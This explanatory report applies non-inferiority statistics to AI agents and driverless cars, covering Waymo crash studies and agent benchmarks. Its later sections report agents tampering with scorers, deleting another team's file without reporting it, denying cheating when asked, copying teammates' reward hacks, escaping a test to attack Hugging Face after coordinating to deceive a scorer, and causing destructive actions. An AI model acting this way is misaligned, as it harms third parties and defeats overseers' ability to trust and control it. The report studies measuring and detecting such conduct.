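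This monitor also assumes that 5 errors per 10,000 changes is still the right benchmark. If the engineers have improved to 3, an agent that stays at 5 will still look normal. A company that continues to assign some changes at random to engineers can instead monitor the agent's share of all errors. If the agent and the engineers make equal numbers of changes, an agent that is as safe as the engineers should cause half of the errors, and one that is twice as dangerous should cause two-thirds. These shares stay the same if both error rates fall by the same proportion. But this comparison is slower. Detecting an agent that is twice as dangerous takes about 55 errors in total, which at rates of 10 and 5 per 10,000 means about 37,000 changes by the agent instead of 17,000.

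*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller already on sale. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, the number they thought they could include within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such cases were likely even without the drug, so the researchers added a concurrent control group.

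Monitoring depends on people reporting harm. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that anyone comparing reported cases with a background rate also try the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, to allow for under-reporting. If the company's customers report only half of the agent's harmful errors, a true rate of 10, which is unacceptable, will appear as 5, which is within the acceptable range.

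Testing can also end early because a product is doing well. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to treatments that work so well that researchers end the trial early. But researchers who do this properly have a control group and decide how good the results must be before they see them. Without such a limit, a company can announce success whenever its figures happen to look best.

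### When 10,000 runs are worth 917

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies similar statistics to AI systems that answer questions and check their own work. The method uses a sample of answers assessed by human experts to choose a rule for which answers the system may release without review. For a 5% limit on errors, a single rule needs 59 error-free answers. To keep the same overall protection when trying 20 rules, a company can test each at the 0.25% level, which takes 117 error-free answers per rule. In a test on financial reports, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as experts assessed more answers, with an error rate of about 1.2%.

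Cho and Sun's guarantee requires independent tasks, and agent tests often violate this. A company might run an agent 100 times on each of 100 tasks and report 10,000 runs. If the agent misunderstands a task once, it will probably misunderstand it again, so the later runs add little information. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if runs on the same task are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* runs per task, the effective number of independent runs is approximately:

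total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

For *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective number of runs is 10,000/10.9 ≈ 917. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 33 per 10,000 instead of 3. Doubling the number of runs per task raises the effective number only to 957. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 1,000 different tasks, with 10 runs each, would raise it to about 5,300.

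A test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the company has to estimate the correlation from less serious errors or earlier agents, or cautiously count each task once. Different tasks can also be related, for example if they all involve the same database. An agent that passes 10,000 varied tasks in one company's systems may still have a flaw that affects every change at another company.

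### New versions and old evidence

These calculations assume that the agent stays the same. A developer that replaces its agent every two months would need about 50,000 tasks a day, all completed without harm, to show that each version's rate of harm is below one in a million. It may be selling the next version before it finishes testing the current one.

Ignoring the earlier versions completely would be wasteful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, analysts should include what they already know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Even methods that are supposed to assume nothing can disagree. After 6,000 changes without an error, two standard choices give upper bounds of 5 and 3.2 errors per 10,000.

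But prior beliefs can matter more than the test. A researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's calculation makes this point about driverless cars in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Suppose an agent causes either 0.1 or 5 errors per 10,000 changes, and it completes 6,000 changes without an error. If the company initially thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had the higher error rate, that probability falls to 0.6%. If it started at 50%, the probability falls to 5%, and if it started at 90%, to 32%. A company that is keen to release its agent should not choose the starting probability alone.

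Suppose an agent causes 1 error per 10,000 changes, and there is a 10% chance that an update has introduced a flaw that raises the rate to 20 per 10,000. If the updated agent then makes 1,000 changes without an error, the probability of the flaw falls below 2%. But if the flaw would raise the rate only to 7 per 10,000, the same result lowers its probability only to about 6%. A short test after each update can therefore catch serious new problems, but it can miss small increases in risk, which can add up over several versions.

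The company can get more from a short test by giving the old and new versions the same tasks and examining those where their results differ. It should include tasks that earlier versions failed. This makes new flaws easier to find, but the tasks are unusually difficult, so the agent's failure rate on them doesn't estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

### Tests that differ from real use

Even a huge test can give the wrong error rate if its tasks differ from the real work. Suppose the agent causes 2 errors per 10,000 routine changes and 62 per 10,000 difficult ones. If 10% of real changes are difficult, its overall rate is 8 per 10,000. If only 1% of test changes are difficult, the measured rate will be 2.6, and the agent will appear about twice as safe as assisted engineers. More testing of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. The company could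 correct for the mix of tasks only if it knew how common difficult changes were in practice and had tested enough of them.

Near misses can also provide more information from a limited test. An agent might try to delete the wrong table and fail only because it lacks permission. If engineers cause one harmful error for every 50 near misses, an agent with the same ratio and 100 near misses in 10,000 changes would be expected to cause 2 harmful errors. If the agent's ratio is instead one for every 10, the expected number is 10. Estimating that ratio to within 50% takes about 15 harmful errors, so testers still need to observe some actual harm. Near misses are most useful for finding problems early and for comparing similar versions of the same agent.

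Simulation can produce millions of tasks cheaply. GlobalSpec reports that Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road testing with simulators, mathematical modelling and tests of specific scenarios. Similarly, a company could use a copy of its database to test an agent in dangerous situations without risking real data.

A simulator contains only the causes of harm that its designers thought to include. Suppose an agent completes 3 million simulated changes and 6,000 real ones without an error. If the simulator is accurate, the rate of harm from the causes it includes is probably below one in a million. For the causes it leaves out, the only evidence is the 6,000 real changes, so the upper bound on the rate of harm is still 5 in 10,000.

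## What has been learned from comparing driverless cars with human drivers?

Driving is the best-documented case of an autonomous system working alongside people whose own tools are improving. American regulators require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, the robotaxi company Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, and police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Many newer human-driven cars can brake automatically in an emergency, so researchers can use these records to compare the same driverless system with ordinary drivers and with drivers of these better-equipped cars.

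Better equipment has not clearly made the average American driver safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal crashes has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, despite automatic braking and other improvements. Distraction or speeding may have cancelled out the gains, or too few people may drive the newest cars to change the average. A safety threshold based on the average driver would hardly have changed in that time, even if drivers of new cars had become much safer.

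### The Swiss Re study

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against two groups of human drivers. One group is all drivers, and the other is drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety technology. The study uses liability claims as a rough measure of crashes in which the driver was at fault. Waymo wrote it with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and announced it in December 2024.

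*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the number of claims against Waymo. The expected numbers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from all drivers | 75 | 25 |
| Claims expected from drivers of 2018–2021 cars | 64 | 20 |
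| Waymo's reduction against all drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Waymo's reduction against drivers of 2018–2021 cars | 86% | 90% |

Unlike in the database example, the choice of human group makes little difference here, because Waymo had far fewer claims than either group would have had. Allowing for chance in Waymo's small number of claims, the reduction compared with drivers of newer cars is between 73% and 94% for property damage claims and between 64% and 99% for bodily injury claims.

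The same figures show how much safer the second group of drivers was than the first. Waymo's own claims cancel out of the calculation:

Property damage: (1 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.12/0.14 ≈ 0.86

Bodily injury: (1 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.08/0.10 = 0.80

Drivers of newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims per mile than all drivers, and 20% fewer bodily injury claims. These figures are calculated from rounded published percentages, so the true differences could be anywhere from 7% to 21% and from 11% to 29%. Technology could plausibly explain the 14%. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly an eighth of the total.

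But people who own newer cars may also drive more carefully or on safer roads, and the study can't separate these effects from the effect of the car itself. A car's model year also doesn't show whether its driver had assistance switched on.

The comparison also limits how much of Waymo's advantage could come from the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen described, in which a new car's ordinary safety devices make its computer driver look good. Waymo had 66 fewer property damage claims than all drivers would have had, while drivers of newer cars would have had 11 fewer than all drivers. Whatever made drivers of newer cars safer therefore accounts for at most about a sixth of Waymo's advantage in property damage claims and about a fifth in bodily injury claims.

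Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) announced that the company's cars were safer than "even the most advanced human-driven vehicles". That was an overstatement, since the newest human-driven cars in the comparison were already about three years old. They are now about five years old, and the oldest about eight, so this benchmark for human drivers with assistance technology is becoming a historical one.

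### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024 to police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas.

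Company reports and police records cover very different events. Companies had to report any contact that caused or might have caused damage, however slight, while more than half of crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the company's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

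They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The risk ratio is 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

This result depends heavily on what counts as a crash:

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
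|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts every scrape by a Waymo car but only the human crashes reported to police. Of the other two rows, the one that includes the "maybe" cases is the more cautious choice.

Teoh and colleagues believe that their method, if anything, overstates Waymo's crash rate, because companies mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" cases. But companies also mentioned it in 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. In total, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Officers may attend a minor crash because the car is driverless, so the higher total doesn't prove that the count was too low, but the method seems less likely to overstate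 the crash rate than the researchers suggest.

### Why the cities differ

The table gives the results for each city. The intervals for individual cities are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
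| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 | 0.1 to 3.7 |

Austin's result is almost uninformative because it is based on two crashes. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is too large to be chance, but much of it comes from how the human crash rates were calculated. The damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where the streets are busier.

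The study also made no adjustment for vehicle type or time of day, because the human mileage figures don't include either. Vehicle type probably matters little, since passenger vehicles account for over 90% of human driving in urban areas. Time of day could matter more, since about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, when crashes are more common among human drivers, the study understates their advantage.

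Waymo's own safety website adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts only passenger vehicles and adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported. The effect on the human baseline is dramatic:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Human injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Waymo's reduction (IIHS) | Waymo's reduction (Waymo) |
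|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction in one analysis and the largest in the other. Its human baseline is five times as high in Waymo's figures as in the other analysis, and the allowance for unreported crashes explains less than a third of the increase. The two analyses also cover different years and count injuries differently, but location is probably the main reason for the gap. The choice of streets can therefore change the human baseline much more than the choice between all cars and newer ones does in the Swiss Re study. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, since a car should be compared with people driving on the same streets, but it also shows how much room there is to choose a flattering comparison.

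### Waymo's latest figures

In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published results covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The counts below are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Crashes on surface streets | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

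The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count also leaves out cases for which Waymo could not obtain a police report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, but the rate would still be 90% below the human rate.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It says this is the right group for measuring how its cars change current road safety, and that it makes no claim about whether they are "safe enough". Its website mentions the Swiss Re comparison with newer cars but does not update it.

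Totals that go back to the first driverless mile can also hide a recent rise in risk. Jang's insurance paper points out that every new software release can change the risk abruptly. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes over the 220 million miles to the end of March. If the injury crash rate had doubled in the following three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles in those three months, slightly more than in the entire IIHS study period, so the company now has enough data to publish separate figures for each quarter.

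### Empty cars and other people's brakes

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted had nobody inside. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, so fewer of its crashes cause injuries even if it drives no better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect using reports from all the companies. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless cars' more serious crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers'. The share was 44% when the driverless car had people in it. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers.

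Fewer injuries are a benefit whatever the reason. But empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that more robotaxi miles could reduce or reverse the benefit. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

This second paper by Jang avoids the problem of missing mileage by comparing the types of crashes rather than how often they happen. It used a language model to classify companies' crash descriptions and compared the results with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes,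 driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front.

These proportions can't show whether driverless cars are safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix. The paper also gives reasons to be careful with the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven that way, apparently because it relied on the company's account. When Jang applied a written version of the "reasonable person" test to the kind of crashes IIHS had examined, 27% qualified instead of 22%. If the same were true of Waymo's driverless crashes, its reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

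The type of crash matters when the human baseline is rising, because some crashes depend on the technology in other people's cars. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and in the IIHS data Waymo's car was usually in front. As more human drivers get automatic braking, they should hit Waymo's cars less often, which will lower Waymo's crash rate even if its software doesn't change. A regulator who compared the new Waymo rate with an old human rate would credit Waymo with an improvement that came from better brakes in other cars.

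### A driver who is always paying attention

Waymo tests its software against NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a simulated human driver who is sober and always watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the method. In each scenario, another road user creates a danger, such as by pulling out in front of the car. The simulated human responds after a delay based on how quickly real drivers react when they are looking at the road, and the delay is longer when the danger develops gradually. Waymo then compares how many collisions the software and the simulated human each have, and how many of those are likely to cause injury.

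The chosen response time largely determines how strict the test is. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 1 second stops after about 26 metres, but one who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo in effect sets its own safety standard by choosing the response time, so outsiders need to be able to check that choice.

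A simulated driver of this kind is closer to the "careful and competent" driver of British law than the average driver is. It is also a fixed standard, because it doesn't change when real drivers become more distracted or buy better cars. To compare driverless cars with assisted human drivers instead, a regulator could give the simulated driver automatic emergency braking and update the braking system as real ones improve.

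However, nobody can check the model against the crash rate of real attentive drivers because, according to Waymo, nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. The test also covers only dangers that someone else creates, so a car could do well on it and still make too many mistakes of its own.

Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the rule-based "careful and competent" driver models used in vehicle regulation as often inaccurate and limited to encounters involving one to three road users. They propose training a model on drone recordings of real traffic instead, and have collected more than 7.5 million vehicle and pedestrian paths. That should make the simulated driver more realistic, but drone footage can't easily show who is drunk or looking at a phone. The footage would also include more cars with driver assistance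 each year, so the baseline would keep changing if the model were regularly retrained.

### Deaths, freeways and other companies

There is still little evidence about deaths. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in its study period, but at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in only about one over the distance they drove. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

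Waymo has driven almost as far as the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the human rate in the IIHS data, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Even if they had been in only three, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that driverless cars might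 cause.

The crash rates from IIHS and Waymo's website all exclude freeways. In November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California regulators had called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. This problem was hard to predict from the cars' excellent record on city streets, and a low average crash rate would not make it acceptable for a car to keep driving into construction zones.

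Other companies can't rely on Waymo's safety record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly below the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had about 59 during its pilot and 64 after it began commercial service. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other competitor because only Waymo published the necessary mileage. Regulators can't approve driverless cars as a group on this evidence, and companies that want to claim their cars are safer than human drivers should have to publish their mileage.

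### Drivers with the newest assistance

None of these studies compares Waymo with people driving the newest cars. The latest driver assistance doesn't necessarily make people safer, though it may be much better than the technology of 2018 to 2021. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers' attention fades because supervising a car that steers itself is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A fair test would need claims or crashes per mile for recent models, with separate figures for when assistance is on and off, and would have to account for who buys these cars.

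Human drivers would have to improve greatly to become safer than Waymo on city streets. Even at the end of the Swiss Re study's confidence intervals least favourable to Waymo, drivers of 2018–2021 cars would have needed 73% fewer property damage claims and 64% fewer bodily injury claims to match its record. Automatic emergency braking achieves far smaller reductions.

Driver assistance is most likely to have changed the human baseline on freeways, because many of the most capable systems are designed mainly for freeway driving. Freeways are also where Waymo has the least evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

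## How are software agents compared with people now?

Most safety tests of software agents compare AI models with each other, and there is no public record of programmers' mistakes comparable to the crash data for human drivers. To set a threshold relative to people, a tester needs to know how often people cause harm on the same tasks and whether those people used AI, and needs to choose a margin in advance. Few current tests include even the human rate of harm.

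### Gray Swan's cheating test

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

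The 20 models' scores range from 0.8% to 62.8%. They show which models cheat more, but not whether any model is safer than a person, because an engineer in a hurry might delete the same file and Gray Swan publishes no human rate alongside the scores. The table shows how much the human rate could change the comparison, using invented rates of 10% for engineers without AI and 2% for engineers with their usual assistants.

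| Model | Runs with cheating | Risk ratio to unaided engineers (10%) | Risk ratio to assisted engineers (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5.1 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6.3 | 31 |

With these human rates, the models at the top and bottom of the table get the same verdict whether they are compared with assisted or unaided engineers. The two in between look safer than unaided engineers but more dangerous than assisted ones. The models' measured rates are also subject to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.9 times that of assisted engineers.

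The average also doesn't show whether a model cheats in many scenarios or only a few. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could use the first model safely if it avoided that kind of task. The scores don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work, because the scenarios give them an opportunity to cheat. A human rate from everyday work would therefore be the wrong comparison, and the engineers would have to attempt the same scenarios.

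That would be expensive but possible. If assisted engineers and an agent both cheat in 4% of runs, the event formula for a margin of 1.5 requires about 256 instances of cheating in total, which takes 3,200 attempts on each side. If each engineer worked through all 25 scenarios, Gray Swan would need 128 engineers, and more if their attempts were correlated. The engineers would also have to believe they were doing ordinary work, since people who know someone is watching for shortcuts will probably take fewer.

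### Other counts of cheating and unauthorised actions

Published rates of cheating are hard to compare even with each other. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits, one by the American standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% arises because the first is a share of logs and the second is a share of passes.

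Instructions also changed the results. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. People compared with the models would need the same instructions, because someone who hasn't been told to stay off the internet may think it fair to search for the answer.

Testers also have to detect cheating without relying on the agent's own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and that most would not admit cheating when asked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files, then compared these methods with human review. People in that study helped check the measurements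 rather than supply a baseline. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect their use. This method would work equally well on human participants, but it counts only the planted shortcuts.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks for which a human baseline would be especially informative. One of the shortcuts in these tasks is skipping a verification step, which the database company's careless engineers also do.

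Whether an agent cheats can depend more on its surroundings than on its habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which let agents see their teammates' work. When the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys them in teams could badly underestimate their rate of harm. People may also copy colleagues' shortcuts, so a fair test would compare an agent team with a human team.

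The most serious incidents are the hardest to express as a rate. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. A tester could count this as one failure or as 1,200. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. Professional security testers are the natural comparison for such agents, because they also agree in advance which systems they may attack. The rate at which they exceed those limits would be a more useful baseline than the rate for programmers in general.

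Some incident counts can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, including 622 destructive actions. If these came from 10 million tasks, the reported rate would be about 0.6 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks. If they came from a billion, it would be about 0.006. Nobody has verified the reports, and many users never post about what went wrong. The collection is a good source of ideas for test scenarios, but it can't show whether agents are more destructive than people.

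### What guidance asks of a human baseline

Published guidance already covers much of what these tests lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover the conditions under which people take a test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed advice for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who claims that an AI system is at least as safe as an existing process should match the two on tasks, data and working conditions, look for differences that could distort the comparison, and justify the choice of comparator. The developer should then show non-inferiority at a stated level of confidence.

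The advice for updates is weaker. The suggested standard is "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version or another system. A developer can meet it by running a test too small to detect degradation. If each version only has to match the last, small losses can also add up over successive updates.

The headline results from Gray Swan, Kouremetis and Vaid fall short of this guidance. They compare models with other models, or the same models under different conditions. They include no assisted or unaided people, so they report no margin relative to either group. Lee and colleagues' own case study does include a human comparator and a limit set in advance.

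### Can 200 tenders show that AI is no worse?

The case study, published in January 2026, concerns a government process for choosing suppliers. Two people normally score each tender independently and resolve their differences through discussion or a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two. Lee and colleagues compared both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with the AI 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is "no worse (slightly better)" and that governments can safely adopt it.

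Lee and colleagues set a 5% limit in advance but apply it ambiguously. They define it as a limit on the difference between the two arrangements, then compare it with the AI arrangement's own rate of 2.8%. They say the result holds with 95% confidence but report no confidence interval. The intervals below are approximate and are calculated by counting each tender as either consistent or inconsistent. A rate of 2.8% would then be 5.6 tenders, which is not a whole number, so the published rates are probably averages over several scores or reviewers.

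| Possible meaning of the claim | Result | Approximate 95% interval | Do 200 tenders support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency with AI is below 5% | 2.8% | 1.3% to 6.1% | No |
| AI adds less than 5 percentage points | −0.2 points | −3.5 to 3.1 points | Yes |
| AI adds no inconsistency at all | −0.2 points | −3.5 to 3.1 points | No |
| Inconsistency is less than 1.5 times the human rate | 0.93 | 0.3 to 2.9 | No |

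The data support only a very lenient version, which adds 5 points to the human rate of 3%. The AI arrangement could then be inconsistent 8% of the time, more than two and a half times as often as people. If the two arrangements were equally consistent, Lee and colleagues would have needed about 4,300 tenders to show with 90% power that the AI arrangement's rate of inconsistency was less than 1.5 times the human rate.

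The study's choice of measure would be a problem even with a larger sample. Tenders have no definitive correct score, so the study measures agreement, but the main reason to have a second reviewer is to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer misjudges 3% of tenders. A second reviewer who is always right will disagree on exactly those, giving an inconsistency rate of 3%. One who makes all the same mistakes will score better, with a rate of 0%, despite catching none of them. Lee and colleagues could have planted known flaws in the synthetic tenders and counted how many each pair missed.

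The pilot was compared with a "human-only process". If government reviewers now use AI to read tenders, the comparison shows only how the pilot performed against the old way of working. And because one person still reviewed every tender in the pilot, it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o works alone.

### Non-inferiority tests in agent research

A few agent developers already use non-inferiority margins, mainly to show that a cheaper agent performs about as well as an expensive one. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026), a small, fast model makes an agent's routine choices and hands the rest to a large one. Wu and Lim compared this setup with the large model alone on 100 tasks, using three different large models. They decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points in task success.

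With the model Kimi K3, the success rate fell from 100% to 98%. This met Wu and Lim's rule, which used only the measured difference. But the confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 points to no loss, so the result fails a proper non-inferiority test, as they acknowledge. They report that the other two large models pass.

One of those passes is also doubtful. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both arrangements succeeded on the same 86 tasks, and the published interval for the difference is zero to zero. Wu and Lim calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own results, which can't produce a loss if the sample contains none. By the rule of three, no lost tasks in 100 is still compatible with losing about 3%, which is more than the margin allows. The comparator also varied between runs. Qwen3.8-Max, another large model, working alone, succeeded on 88% of the tasks in one run and 91% in another.

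Smaller tests can support even less. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studied a way to keep agents within fixed rules, such as giving refunds only after checking a customer's identity. It tested part of this method on 15 customer-service tasks and rightly called every comparison of outcomes inconclusive. Even if an agent lost none of 15 tasks, its true loss could be as high as 18%, so the test could not show that the loss was within a margin of 10 percentage points. Showing that would take at least 29 tasks without a loss.

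Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result less cautiously in *Operon-S1*. They added a fast decision model to a biology agent and report "no measurable change" in its score on five of six benchmarks. They give no margin, so a reader can't tell whether the tests ruled out a loss that would matter.

All of these comparisons are between agents, and they measure task success rather than harm. Another of Wu and Lim's experiments shows why success is a poor substitute for harm. They gave the decision model the same choices in two versions. In the first, a tempting wrong option was to look up more information, and in the second it was to make an irreversible change. The model chose correctly 84% of the time in the first version and 83% in the second, but it wrongly made an irreversible change in 1.7% of decisions in the first and 10.0% in the second. A test that counted only correct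 choices would have missed this nearly sixfold difference in the more serious kind of error.

### Should the whole system be tested instead?

Radpour objects to testing agents alone and would judge the researcher and the AI together. He criticizes a laboratory-safety benchmark whose developers consider current models unsafe for laboratories because they don't exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. A tired researcher on a night shift might notice only half of all hazards. With an AI that detects 70%, the two together would miss 15% instead of 50%, if their mistakes are independent. Radpour also argues that a false warning takes a little of the researcher's time, while a missed hazard can be catastrophic.

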